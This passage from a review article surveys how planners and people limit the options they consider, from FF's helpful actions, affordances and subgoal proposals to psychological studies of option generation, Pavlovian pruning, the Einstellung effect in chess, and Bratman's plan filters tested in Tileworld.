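2. FF applies all three actions at once. The robot is now in B as well as A, and both balls are on the floor of A. The robot also still holds them, because in the relaxed problem dropping a ball does not end the holding.
3. The robot can now drop both balls in B, which achieves the goal.
4. Working backwards, FF finds that dropping the balls in B requires holding them, which is already true, and being in B, which requires moving there.

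The relaxed plan is therefore to move and then drop each ball. It has three actions, so FF estimates that the goal is three steps away. Of the three actions available in the current state, only moving supplies something the plan needs after its first step. It is therefore the only *helpful action*, and the branching factor falls from three to one.

Some helpful actions are bad ones. If the robot had started with empty grippers, moving to B would still have counted as helpful, because the robot has to be in B at some point in the relaxed plan. FF uses its distance estimate to reject such moves. Picking up a ball would lower the estimate from five to four, while moving empty-handed would leave it at five. FF searches outward through helpful actions until it finds a state with a lower estimate, commits to the path to that state, and repeats the search from there.

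The saving varies between problems. In one large factory-scheduling task, FF examined 637 states with an average of 821 available actions each, of which only 12 were helpful. In the card game Freecell, about 70% of actions were helpful. Hoffmann and Nebel also ran FF's basic search on 939 tasks from 20 domains, with and without the pruning, and limited each run to 150 seconds. Pruning made the search significantly faster in 15 domains and slower in two. The average time fell from 141 to 14 seconds in factory scheduling and from 111 to 12 seconds in parcel delivery. These averages probably understate the gain, because an unsolved task counted as only 150 seconds.

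But the benchmarks suited the method. Hoffmann and Nebel had used several of them while developing FF, and they attribute its success to the simple structure of most of the tasks. When they gave it random logic problems in which every choice constrained many others, it solved few beyond the smallest.

### When helpful actions exclude every solution

In one of the two domains where pruning did harm, the planner has to transport objects in a briefcase. In the relaxed problem, an object that travels from home to the office is in both places afterwards, so leaving it in the briefcase never causes a problem. Relaxed plans therefore never take anything out. With pruning, FF didn't either, and its basic search solved none of these tasks in time.

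Hoffmann and Nebel give an abstract example of the same failure, which works like a kitchen with a single ring and an oven. The soup is hot on the ring, and the host wants the bread hot too. Putting the bread on the ring would heat it in one step, but the soup would go cold. Turning on the oven and putting the bread in takes two steps but keeps both hot. The relaxed problem leaves out the cooling of the soup, so the one-step method looks better. The only helpful actions are putting the bread on the ring and putting the soup back, so the planner can never turn on the oven.

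FF could avoid this by collecting the useful first steps of every relaxed plan, including the longer ones. Hoffmann and Nebel report that this set would always contain the first step of every shortest real plan. But in all the domains where they tested it, the set contained every available action, so it pruned nothing. FF therefore uses a smaller set despite the risk. If its first search fails, it starts over with a slower search that considers all actions.

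Another option is to prefer helpful actions without excluding the others, as the planner in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) can. It keeps one list of all the states it could examine next and another of only those reached by preferred actions. It alternates between the two lists, so at least half its effort goes to preferred actions.

*Preferred Operators and Deferred Evaluation in Satisficing Planning* (Richter and Helmert, 2009) compared these approaches on 1,612 tasks from planning competitions, using four distance estimates with each of two kinds of search. In seven of the eight settings, the planner solved the most tasks with two lists, sometimes in a version that favours the preferred list for the next 1,000 states whenever the search makes progress. In the eighth, pruning solved slightly more. With FF's estimate and standard search, the planner solved an average of 75% of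 tasks per domain without preferences, 85% with pruning and a restart if it failed, and 87% with two lists. Most of the benefit thus came from using preferences in either way. Pruning came close to two lists because the restricted search rarely failed on these tasks. An agent that could not restart would have more reason to prefer two lists.

### Affordances

FF needs an exact description of every action, which a robot in an ordinary room does not have. The robot might instead consider only actions that are likely to work. Psychologists call the actions that a situation makes possible for an agent *affordances*. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) builds on a precise definition of the term that Khetarpal and others developed in 2020 and 2021.

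The definition starts from an *intent*, the result that an action is meant to have. For an action o in a state s, the intent is a probability distribution P_I over the sequences of events τ that should follow. The action is an affordance in that state if

d(P_I(τ | s, o), P(τ | s, o)) ≤ ζ

where P is the distribution of what would really happen, d measures how far apart the two distributions are, and ζ is the largest gap the designer will accept. "Pick up the block" is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block. From across the room the hand would close on air, so there it is not.

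An affordance may not help with the current goal. A robot can pick up an uncovered red block whether its job is to build a tower or clear the table. Ruling out actions that would fail can still greatly shorten a search. In a 10-step task that only one sequence solves, cutting the choices at each step from 100 actions to five reduces the average number of random tries from 10²⁰ to about 10 million.

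In case the five omit a necessary action, Khetarpal and colleagues give the excluded actions a small share of the probability, much like the mixing in Levin tree search. They prove that an agent can also adapt the share to each task. For 10-step plans, adapting it takes at most about 63 times as many tries as using the best share for every task.

In the earlier work, researchers hand-wrote programs that specified when an action had achieved its intent. Khetarpal and colleagues instead had a language model list the affordances, guided by written rules such as "a block is movable only if nothing is on top of it." The model also predicted what each action would do. They tested this in a simulation where a robot arm had to move blocks close together, and allowed four simulated searches per decision.

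With three blocks, the planner that considered all actions found no reward in its four searches and never finished the task within 10 steps. The planner with affordances needed 2.75 searches on average and finished in five steps. It finished in two with a perfect list of affordances, so the language model's list was far from ideal. Using the model's list didn't reduce calls to the language model, which averaged 43 with the list and 40 without one. With seven blocks, affordances raised the average reward from −0.84 to 0.21, but each average covers only four runs, and the results with affordances varied widely.

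### Proposing actions for a nearer goal

A distant goal can be a poor guide to the next few actions. In a simulated task called PushT, a pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into a target position. If the pusher is on the wrong side of the block, it must first move around it, which brings the block no closer to the target.

*SAGE* (Cheng, Zhang and Wang, 2026) deals with this by predicting a subgoal. Its planner uses a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what a sequence of actions will lead to. The ordinary planner draws 300 action sequences at random, scores each by how close its predicted result is to the final goal, and refines the best ones over 30 rounds. SAGE adds two networks trained on recorded examples. One predicts the situation the agent should reach within the next 15 to 25 steps, and the other proposes action sequences that might lead there. The planner scores the proposals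 against the subgoal, carries out the best one, and repeats from the new situation.

When the goal was 25 steps away, the ordinary planner succeeded in 89.3% of trials and SAGE in 94.0%. At 150 steps, the ordinary planner succeeded in 4.7% and SAGE in 64.7%. Nearly all of this gain came from scoring action sequences against the subgoal. Scoring random sequences this way gave a success rate of 58.7%, while proposing sequences for the subgoal but scoring them against the final goal gave only 6.7%.

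The proposals mattered more in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. At 150 steps, success rose from 20.7% to 51.3% with subgoal scoring alone, and to 67.3% when the proposals were added. Without the world model to check them, the proposals succeeded in only 1.3% of trials. The gains also depended on the rest of the system, since success in PushT at 150 steps rose only from 1.3% to 8.7% with a different world model and a smaller search budget.

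### Narrowing down the goals

An agent that uses goals to choose its actions also has to choose its goals, and there can be as many possible goals as actions. *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (Bagaria and Schaul, 2023) studies this problem in programs that learn games where rewards are rare. The designer supplies a huge set of *proto-goals*, which are events the program could try to bring about. In a game with text messages, for example, there might be one for each word that could appear on the screen.

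The program first applies hard pruning. It discards any proto-goal that it has never seen happen, that it could not reach from any known state, or that it cannot control. To test for control, it estimates how likely the event is if it tries to cause it and if it tries to avoid it. If the two estimates are about the same, as they would be for sunny weather, it drops the proto-goal. It then applies soft weighting, and chooses each remaining goal g with a probability proportional to

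R(g) + 1/√N(g)

where R(g) is the average reward the program received when it achieved g, and N(g) is the number of times it has done so. This favours goals that are rewarding or new. When the program can reliably achieve two goals, such as getting a key and reaching a door, it adds the combination as another possible goal.

Bagaria and Schaul tested the method on a puzzle in which the player must push a word into place to change the rules and then touch the right block. Their program learned to solve it within 200 million frames, while Agent57, a strong program that seeks out novelty, did not. But Agent57 doesn't need a designer to supply proto-goals, and with careful tuning it eventually made progress on the puzzle. Bagaria and Schaul's program also had to pursue the game's own reward for part of its training. It did best when it did this 10% of the time, and never solved the puzzle when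 it pursued only goals it had chosen.

People seem to choose goals on similar grounds. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews evidence that people return to tasks they have succeeded at and move on to harder ones as they improve. People also copy goals from others, which saves them from working out for themselves what is worth pursuing.

A goal limits what people consider. In experiments that Molinaro and Collins describe, participants planned a route to one of two equally distant targets, and a disruption sometimes moved them closer to the other one. They typically kept going to the target they had chosen, even though switching would have been quicker. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people resist changing goals because reorganising their attention and actions around a new one takes effort.

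## How past experience brings options to mind in people

The dinner host with a goal such as "hot food" could serve dozens of dishes, but only three or four come to mind. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that people make such decisions in two stages. Values cached from past experience first bring a few options to mind, and the person then chooses among them based on their value in the current context.

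Morris and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of value work together, although psychologists have usually treated them as competitors, with cached values producing habits and context-specific values producing deliberate choices. Habit may make the host think of the usual lasagne, for example, but the host can then reject it because a guest cannot eat wheat. AlphaGo similarly used a trained network to propose moves for a tree search to examine.

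### Why a few candidates are enough

Morris and colleagues simulated an agent that chooses repeatedly among 1,000 actions and has 1,025 units of time. Looking up cached values takes no time, working out one action's context-specific value takes 1 unit, and carrying out an action takes 25. For each choice, the agent takes the K actions with the highest cached values, works out their context-specific values and carries out the best one. It therefore has time for about 1,025/(25 + K) choices, which ranges from 41 if it relies only on cached values to one if it examines all 1,000 actions.

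Both kinds of value have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the researchers varied the correlation between them. When the correlation is 0.5, these assumptions give roughly the following totals:

| How the agent chooses | Choices | Average value per choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cached value, no thinking | 41 | 1.6 | 66 |
| Best of the 5 with the highest cached values | 34 | 2.4 | 83 |
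| Best of 5 random actions | 34 | 1.2 | 40 |
| Best of all 1,000 | 1 | 3.2 | 3 |

In the simulations, the best number of candidates was between 2 and 12 whenever the two values were imperfectly correlated. When they matched perfectly, the agent did best by following its cached values without thinking. Examining every action was never best, and choosing candidates at random always worked much worse than choosing those with high cached values.

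The advantage depends on how long actions take. With a correlation of 0.5 and actions that took only 5 units, the agent did best by acting on cached values alone, because it could make up for poor choices by acting more often. With only 20 actions that took 100 units each, examining all of them was nearly as good as examining a few. Morris and colleagues also left out once-in-a-lifetime decisions, such as where to go to college, where thinking takes trivial time compared with living with the result.

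The simulation also lets the agent pick out the best few of 1,000 cached values for free, although finding them quickly is part of what the theory has to explain. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018), in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, describe one way to do it. In their model, the chance of drawing option i is proportional to

e^(βQᵢ)

where Qᵢ is the option's past value and β controls how strongly the draw favours good options. This is soft weighting, since even a bad option has some chance of coming to mind. To draw a set, the agent gives each option a random number from an exponential distribution, divides it by the option's probability, and keeps the options with the lowest results. A brain that could do this for all its stored options at once would need very little time, however many it had stored.

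Phillips and colleagues tested agents that drew 10 candidates out of 1,000 in this way. When past and current values correlated at 0.75, these agents earned almost twice as much as agents that chose by past value alone. When the correlation was low, both kinds of agent did badly.

### Dinner after dental surgery

To find out whether people decide in two stages, Morris and colleagues ran nine experiments and analysed data from 3,972 participants. The dishes people usually like also tend to be good choices tonight, so the researchers had to invent situations in which an option's usual value differed from its current value.

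In the first experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and that their doctor had told them to avoid moist food, food with seeds and food that needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook. They then listed up to eight foods that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once. Finally, they rated each food from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it in general (a measure of its cached value) and on how good it would be under the restrictions. The two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

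Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were above the midpoint of the scale for general liking and 13% were below it. Only 49% were above the midpoint for suitability that night, and 33% were below it. Of the final choices, however, 85% were above the midpoint for suitability and 3% were below it.

The researchers did not know which foods had failed to come to mind, so they had to estimate how much each kind of value mattered. They sorted each person's foods into four groups by whether each food was above or below average on each rating. They assumed that the foods people could have thought of were spread evenly over the four groups, so they could use each group's share of the listed foods to measure how easily its foods came to mind. In a regression, being generally liked raised this share by 0.26, while being suitable raised it by 0.085. A second regression predicted which of the listed foods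 people chose. The coefficient for suitability was 3.3, and the coefficient for general liking was −0.20, which was not reliably different from zero.

In another experiment, 90 people chose a meal for a friend with similar restrictions, knowing they would not eat any of it. They still thought mainly of foods they liked. The coefficient was 0.31 for general liking and 0.091 for suitability.

These results have two other possible explanations. People may know more dishes they like than dishes they dislike, so even random recall would produce mostly liked ones. They also eat what they like more often, so foods may come to mind because they are familiar rather than because they are liked. A third experiment tested the second explanation by asking 105 people how often they ate each food. The coefficient for general liking was 0.13, compared with 0.047 for how often they ate the food and 0.039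 for suitability. To rule out the first explanation, the researchers needed a task in which they knew every option and set its value themselves.

### Values trained in the laboratory

Morris and colleagues randomly assigned each month of the year between 1 and 12 points, and participants learned these values over 132 choices between pairs of months. Participants then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, and they earned more money for later letters. The researchers stressed that the earlier points were irrelevant to this question. Afterwards, participants marked the months that had come to mind.

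Months with more points came to mind more often, but the effect was small. In the first version, with 324 people, each extra point raised the odds by about 3%, so the odds for a 12-point month were about 40% higher than for a 1-point month. In a repeat with 373 people, the rise was about 2% per point. Once a month had come to mind, its third letter strongly affected whether people chose it, but its points had no detectable effect.

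A further version separated value from frequency. Some months were worth equal points, but participants chose half of them about 13 times in training and the other half about 6 times. The months they had chosen more often were not reliably more likely to come to mind later.

The evidence is weaker for losses. When the researchers combined the three versions, they found that the worst months also came to mind somewhat more often than middling ones, which suggests that extreme values attract attention. They therefore ran a larger experiment with 1,787 people. Half learned months that won points, and half learned months that lost them. In the group that won points, each extra point raised the odds of a month coming to mind by about 2%. In the other group, months with smaller losses were not reliably more likely to come to mind. Morris and colleagues suggest that the pulls towards good options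 and extreme ones may have cancelled out, or that only gains affect what comes to mind.

Most of this evidence relies on people remembering what crossed their minds. Morris and colleagues asked people afterwards because asking during the decision might have changed it. In a pilot experiment, people reported thinking of 3.7 foods on average, and those who had 25 seconds to decide reported about 0.7 more than those who had 5 seconds. These numbers are plausible, but the lists could still be inaccurate. If people are better at remembering the candidates they liked, their reports would exaggerate the effect of cached value.

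Phillips and colleagues avoided this problem by working only from people's choices. Their 205 participants learned 14 nouns, half worth 0 to 2 points and half worth 8 to 10, and saw each word and its value equally often. They then answered eight unrelated questions, such as which word had the most vertical lines in its letters. They answered with high-point words more often than chance. In the model that best explained their answers, people first draw a small set of words and then compare them. Past value had 17% of the weight in the draw on average, and less than 10% for about half the participants. The rest of the weight went to the word's value for the current question, which participants could perhaps guess roughly from cues such as the word's length.

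Eye movements may offer a more direct measure. In *Flexible decisions arise from resource-rational memory sampling*, Nicholas, Chen and Mattar (2026) recorded where people looked on a blank screen while making a decision. People looked towards the places where they had earlier encountered relevant information, and where they looked influenced what they chose. A neural network trained on the task reproduced both the choices and the eye movements by learning to balance the effort of retrieving a memory against the expected benefit. However, the experiment tracked which experiences people recalled, not which actions they considered.

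### Memory and new ideas

Older theories explain option generation through memory, without giving value a separate role. Features of a situation call up actions associated with it. In Gary Klein's account of expert decisions, for example, an experienced firefighter recognises a type of fire, and a workable response comes to mind with it. Another example is Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab's "take the first" rule, under which experienced people do well by choosing one of the first options they think of.

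Johnson and Raab tested their rule with handball players. According to *Option generation in decision making* (Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä, 2015), the players' first options tended to be better than their later ones, and players who considered more options chose worse. In the simulation by Morris and colleagues, extra candidates take time but never lead to a worse choice, because the agent evaluates each one perfectly. But a player who has to judge quickly can mistake a poor option for a good one, so each poor option that comes to mind adds a chance of error.

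A theory based on memory alone can explain why good options come first, since people have usually practised good actions more. It has more trouble explaining why extra practice made no reliable difference for months with equal points, or why value affected answers about the 14 nouns, which participants saw equally often. Phillips and colleagues also asked participants to recall the nouns at the end, and fitted their models using only the words each person could recall. Past value still affected the answers, so participants were not just forgetting the low-point words. But participants recalled high-point words earlier, which suggests that value may work partly by making memories easier to retrieve.

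Morris and colleagues tried to separate the theories by asking people for the worst option. If value were just another cue, people should be able to search for bad dinners as easily as good ones, much as a car buyer can search for cars above or below $20,000. In the experiment, 387 people named either the dinner they would most want someone to cook for them or the one they would least want. People searching for a bad dinner thought of foods they liked over six times as often as people searching for a good dinner thought of foods they disliked.

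This is good but not conclusive evidence that people find it hard to reverse the search. The instructions limited answers to normal meals someone would reasonably cook, and people probably like most of those. A version with months avoided this problem and showed a smaller effect in the same direction. However, the researchers ran it twice, and the second, larger run was not significant by itself. They call the combined result preliminary.

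Other evidence shows that memory affects choice, whatever role value plays. Salant, Spenkuch and Almog (2025), in *The Memory Premium*, found that people tend to choose options they remember over ones they do not, even when the others are objectively better. The tendency grows with repetition and fades with time. Their laboratory experiment suggests that people use memory to decide which options deserve careful thought. Neuroscience News' *How Imperfect Memory Causes Poor Choices* describes a brain-imaging study in which memory regions were much more active when people answered open-ended questions than when they picked from a list. During the open-ended questions, these regions also communicated more with regions that represent value.

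Value and memory together may not fully explain which options come to mind. Experiments by Tracey Mills and Jonathan Phillips with more than 2,000 participants, reported in Nautilus (2023), suggest that people do not simply think of what is typical or what they value most.

People also come up with options they have never tried, which have no cached value of their own. According to *Seeking New Information With Old Questions* (2025), children and adults reuse possibilities they have considered before and combine parts of them into new ones. Del Missier and colleagues studied more directly how well people produce ideas. They gave 141 students six minutes each to list solutions to three problems: a shortage of parking in a city centre, a children's charity that needed money, and energy use at home. The students also took tests of memory, intelligence and other abilities, including one in which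 they listed as many uses as they could for objects such as a brick.

Together, students' knowledge of the problem and their scores on the tests of memory, mental control, intelligence and verbal fluency explained 5% to 16% of the differences in how many solutions they listed. Their scores for unusual uses explained another 14% to 19%. Part of this gain may arise because listing uses and listing solutions both reward writing long lists quickly. Del Missier and colleagues tried to allow for this by first controlling for how many words each student could list in a category or beginning with a given letter.

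Their results are compatible with the two-stage account because they concern how many options people can produce when they try, not which ones come to mind first. When students listed more solutions, their best solution was better but the average quality was lower. We would expect this if good options tend to come first and an occasional excellent one comes late. Stopping early therefore makes sense for a handball player with a second to decide, but less so for a charity with a week to find new funding.

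Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, suggest another way to divide value. An option's *intrinsic value* is how pleasant it is to do, and its *extrinsic value* is how well it serves a goal. For most people, running 10 kilometres in cold rain has low intrinsic value, but it may have high extrinsic value for someone trying to stay fit. Morris and colleagues say that this distinction closely matches their own, but the two don't always match. A runner who has trained in the rain for years may have a high cached value for it, based entirely on its usefulness. The dinner experiments measured how much people liked each food, so they cannot show whether useful but unpleasant actions come to mind as readily as pleasant ones.

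### Evidence from brain damage

If value helps people think of options, damage to the brain regions that represent value should make it harder to think of them. Peters, Fellows and Sheldon (2017) studied patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Morris and colleagues report that these patients had difficulty coming up with possible solutions to problems, and that Peters, Fellows and Sheldon concluded that value is important for generating options.

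The finding supports a role for value but does not show which kind. Morris and colleagues locate the computation of cached values mainly in the basal ganglia, which lie deeper in the brain. The ventromedial area also seems to represent values that people work out on the spot. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices in Obesity?* (Zhang and Coppin, 2018) describes an experiment in which people judged combinations they had never tasted, such as tea-flavoured jelly. Activity in the ventromedial area reflected values people had constructed from their memories of the separate ingredients.

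Memory seems to help people evaluate options as well as think of them. Zhang and Coppin report that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential for remembering events, had trouble choosing between two familiar foods even when both were in front of them.

### Dropping a plan after a loss

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) found that people often stop thinking through a sequence of moves when they come to a large loss, even if a larger gain lies beyond it. The loss serves as a quick estimate of the value of everything that follows.

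In the experiment, 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two exits, and each move won or lost a fixed amount: a gain of 140 or 20 pence, a loss of 20 pence, or a large loss, set at 70, 100 or 140 pence depending on the group. The volunteers first learned where every move led. They then had to plan sequences of two to eight moves to earn as much as possible, choosing among up to 256 sequences.

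Suppose a volunteer in the 70-pence group has three moves left. One route loses 70 pence, loses 20 and then wins 140, for a net gain of 50 pence. The best route that avoids the large loss ends 20 pence down. Volunteers who faced only these three moves usually accepted the large loss. When the same moves came at the end of a five-move plan, volunteers tended to avoid the loss and missed the gain that followed.

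Huys and colleagues explained the choices with a model in which a person may stop thinking ahead after any move. The value the person gives to action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + (1 − γ) × (value of the best next action)

where R is the immediate gain or loss and γ is the probability of stopping. The model uses one value of γ after a large loss and another after all other moves. The probability of stopping was higher after a large loss for 40 of the 46 volunteers. A model in which people always looked ahead to the end predicted 77% of their choices. The best model, which included this pruning, predicted 91%.

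In the 140-pence group, pruning cost nothing because volunteers could always avoid the large loss by taking an equally good route. Pruning cost money in the other two groups, most of all in the 70-pence group, but volunteers pruned just as much. Huys and colleagues therefore call the pruning *Pavlovian*, meaning that it is a reflex triggered by something good or bad, whatever the reflex leads to. Pigeons show a similar reflex when they peck at a light that signals food, even if every peck cancels the food.

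To test whether the volunteers looked past the losses but simply hated losing, Huys and colleagues gave each gain and loss its own weight in the model. Volunteers treated large losses as about 1.4 times as important as equal gains, but pruning was still needed to explain their choices.

The best model also included a direct pull towards boxes that had previously led to rewards. One box was a useful stop on the way to the 140-pence gain, but only if the volunteer had another move left. On their last move, volunteers still went there about 40% of the time, and lost 20 pence when they could have gained 20. Something like a cached value was affecting the choice itself, not just what came to mind. This doesn't fit neatly with the division of labour Morris and colleagues propose, though people choosing between two known exits may have less need to generate options.

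Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, repeated the experiment with 30 depressed and 31 healthy people. They again found strong pruning. In the healthy group, the probability of stopping after a large loss was about 0.6. At that rate, a gain of 140 right after a large loss counts as only 56. These participants gave large gains about three times as much weight as large losses, so dislike of losing cannot explain the pruning.

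The 2012 experiment also found that healthy volunteers with more symptoms of low mood pruned more. Faulkner and colleagues found no difference in pruning between depressed and healthy people, and no relation to the severity of depression. Their task used only the 140-pence loss, so it did not test whether people keep pruning when it costs them money. *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* (2024) used the 70-point loss, and a model with pruning again explained the choices best. People with the disorder pruned more than others.

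People also use signals other than large losses. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (2025), participants steered a spaceship through three moves, some with uncertain results. They tended to ignore branches that depended on unlikely outcomes, and younger and older adults did this to a similar degree. This is usually safer than pruning after a loss, because an unlikely branch adds little to a plan's expected value unless its stakes are very high.

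A planner that drops a branch must assign it some value. The pruning model of Huys and colleagues counts everything beyond the cut as zero. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) proposes using a cached value instead, so that past experience provides an estimate for the part of the plan the person has not examined. Pruning would then do much less harm, because a branch that usually leads to a large gain would keep some of its value. But Huys and colleagues had tried a version of this idea, and it did not explain their volunteers' choices any better.

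### When a familiar move hides a better one

Experts have strong priors, which usually help them. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes a study of chess players looking for the best move. The experts looked more often than intermediate players at the pieces that mattered, and the difference appeared within their first five glances at the board.

The same knowledge can keep people from seeing a better move, which psychologists call the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for a mental set. In experiments that Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet published in 2008, chess players worked on positions with two solutions, one familiar and one shorter but less familiar. Many experts found the familiar solution and missed the shorter one. The familiar solution reduced their performance to about that of players three standard deviations below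 them in skill. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

The effect complicates the two-stage account. In the simulation by Morris and colleagues, the candidates come to mind together and don't affect one another. For the chess players, the first candidate kept others from coming to mind, so the quality of the whole set depended on which move came first. An agent could face this problem even with soft weighting, because the better move may have a reasonable chance of coming to mind at the start but a much lower one after the agent has thought of the familiar move.

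Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested how bad a familiar move has to be before players give it up. They tracked the eye movements of experts and novices on problems where the best move was in a different part of the board from the familiar one. When the familiar move was good but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it throughout. Some experts gradually shifted their attention away from it and found the best move. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

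Evaluating a candidate move therefore protects players from bad familiar moves much better than from moderately good ones, because a player who has found a decent move has little reason to keep looking. Greater skill seems to help, since Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found that the strongest players in their experiments were the least susceptible to the effect.

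## Plans and norms that rule options out in advance

People sometimes stop looking for alternatives on purpose, because they have already made a decision or because they regard some actions as out of the question. This differs from a chess player who fixes on a familiar move, who can miss a better one by accident. A host who has decided on curry doesn't keep comparing it with other dinners, and most hosts never think of stealing the wine.

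### What a plan does once an agent has adopted it

In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that a main purpose of plans is to limit later thought. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this view into an outline for an artificial agent. Its starting point is that thinking takes time, during which the world may change. An agent that compared all its options afresh at every moment would often reach conclusions that were already out of date.

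Suppose someone decides to attend a meeting this afternoon. She now has to work out how to get there. She can ignore any option that would make her miss the meeting, and she can plan the rest of her day assuming she will be there.

A plan can rule out options in advance only if it is fairly stable, since an agent that kept reconsidering its decisions would save no thought. It should also be consistent with the agent's other plans and beliefs, but it need not be complete. People decide to buy a book before they decide how to pay for it, and leaving that open keeps the plan from ruling out too many options. Spending all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy the book with cash, but not with a plan just to buy the book, because a credit card would do.

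### The filter and the override

In Bratman and colleagues' design, one part of the agent uses means-ends reasoning to find ways to complete its existing plans, and another proposes new options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. A *compatibility filter* then drops any option that conflicts with the agent's plans, and the agent weighs only the options that remain.

The filter has to take much less computation than weighing the options, or it would save nothing. A simple filter could check only whether two actions overlap in time. Simple tests make mistakes, and Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it lets through options that conflict with the plan and "clogged" if it blocks options that don't.

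Plans rest on incomplete information, so the agent also needs a way to tell when to reconsider them. A *filter override* runs alongside the compatibility filter and lists conditions that justify reopening a plan. If an incompatible option meets one of these conditions, the agent weighs it against the part of the plan it conflicts with.

Suppose the host has decided to cook from six until eight, and a neighbour suggests a drink. There are three ways this can go:

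- If the drink is at five, it is compatible with the plan. The host weighs it against other ways to spend the hour, such as a nap.
- If the drink is at seven and meets no override condition, the host declines without asking whether it would be more enjoyable than cooking.
- If the drink is at seven but the neighbour is emigrating tomorrow, it may meet a condition such as "last chance to see a friend". The host then weighs the drink against the cooking, and may still decide to cook.

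The compatibility filter is a form of hard pruning, but unlike the priors in the earlier sections, it contains no estimate of how good an option would be. The host's plan rules out the drink however enjoyable it would be. Only the override responds to an option's merits, and it does so crudely.

Plans also affect what the remaining options are worth. Pollack later worked on this with the philosopher John Horty, and in 2001 they proposed measuring the cost of a new option against the background of what the agent already intends to do:

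extra cost = cost of the old and new plans together − cost of the old plan alone

If the trip to the shop and back takes half an hour and buying a birthday card takes five minutes, the whole errand takes 35 minutes. For a host who is going to the shop anyway, it adds only five. Existing plans can also make an option take longer, for example if the only shop that sells cards is across town from the one where the host is buying coconut milk. An agent that valued each option in isolation would misjudge both cases.

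### When thinking again is worth the time

Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when it reconsiders its plan because of an incompatible option, and *bold* when it carries on with the plan. Either response can be a mistake. They illustrate this with Rosie, a repair robot that has brought a new picture tube to fix a faulty computer display and has other jobs waiting.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Outcome |
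|---|---|---|
| Someone had turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, turns it up | Caution pays, because the new solution is far cheaper |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders at length, repairs it | Caution doesn't pay, because the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, replaces it as planned | Caution doesn't pay, because nothing changed |
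| A spare tube of another kind, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Boldness pays |
| A slightly better spare tube, with time to compare the two | Carries on | Boldness doesn't pay |
| A slightly better spare tube, with urgent work waiting | Carries on | Boldness pays, because comparing would have cost too much |

In the last case, Rosie installs the worse tube but would have chosen the other one after comparing them. Bratman and colleagues still count this as good design, because comparing the tubes and switching would have been worse overall than carrying on.

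No override can avoid all the bad cases. An agent that reconsidered only when this would lead to a worthwhile change would already need to know what deliberation would conclude, so it might as well switch plans without deliberating. Designers therefore have to accept some mistakes of each kind. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever a way turns up to avoid using one, even though this will sometimes waste time. But if one tube is nearly as good as another, Rosie should probably ignore spare ones.

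The trade-off can be put as a rough rule. Let p be the probability that reconsidering would change the plan for the better, g the average gain if it does, and c the cost of the time it takes. Reconsidering pays on average when

p × g > c

The agent has to estimate p and g without deliberating, so the override must rely on things the agent can observe with almost no effort, such as the price of a tube. Bratman and colleagues add that an agent might eventually adjust its override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

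### Commitment in a changing world

Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced a simulation called Tileworld in 1990 to study how committed an agent should be to its plans. An agent moves around a grid and scores points by putting tiles into holes. Holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear at a rate the researcher sets, so a plan can become impossible while the agent is carrying it out.

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared bold and cautious agents in a simplified Tileworld. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they gave up on holes that had vanished and used new ones.

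Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a larger experiment. In the original Tileworld, filling holes was the only goal and each hole was worth a fixed score, so an agent had little to deliberate about. In the new version, tiles and holes had shapes, and matching them earned more points. Agents also had to refuel, and could earn points by stockpiling tiles. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at each of 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for every combination. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

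More committed agents generally scored higher, but beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference. The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed one was small in the slowest world, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank again. The advantage was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest settings.

Pollack explains the rise and fall by noting that time spent thinking and missed opportunities both do more harm as the world changes faster. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them, so filtering helps little. In a faster world, time spent thinking does more harm, so filtering helps more. But in a very fast world, an agent completes only a small share of its possible tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. At the fastest setting, both agents scored so poorly that there was hardly any difference left to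 measure.

In both experiments, commitment was useful and its value depended on how fast the world changed, but the results differed in fast-changing worlds. Pollack's most committed agent only lost its lead there, while Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents fell behind. The experiments used different versions of Tileworld and different kinds of filter, so neither result shows how fast a world must change before agents in general should become cautious.

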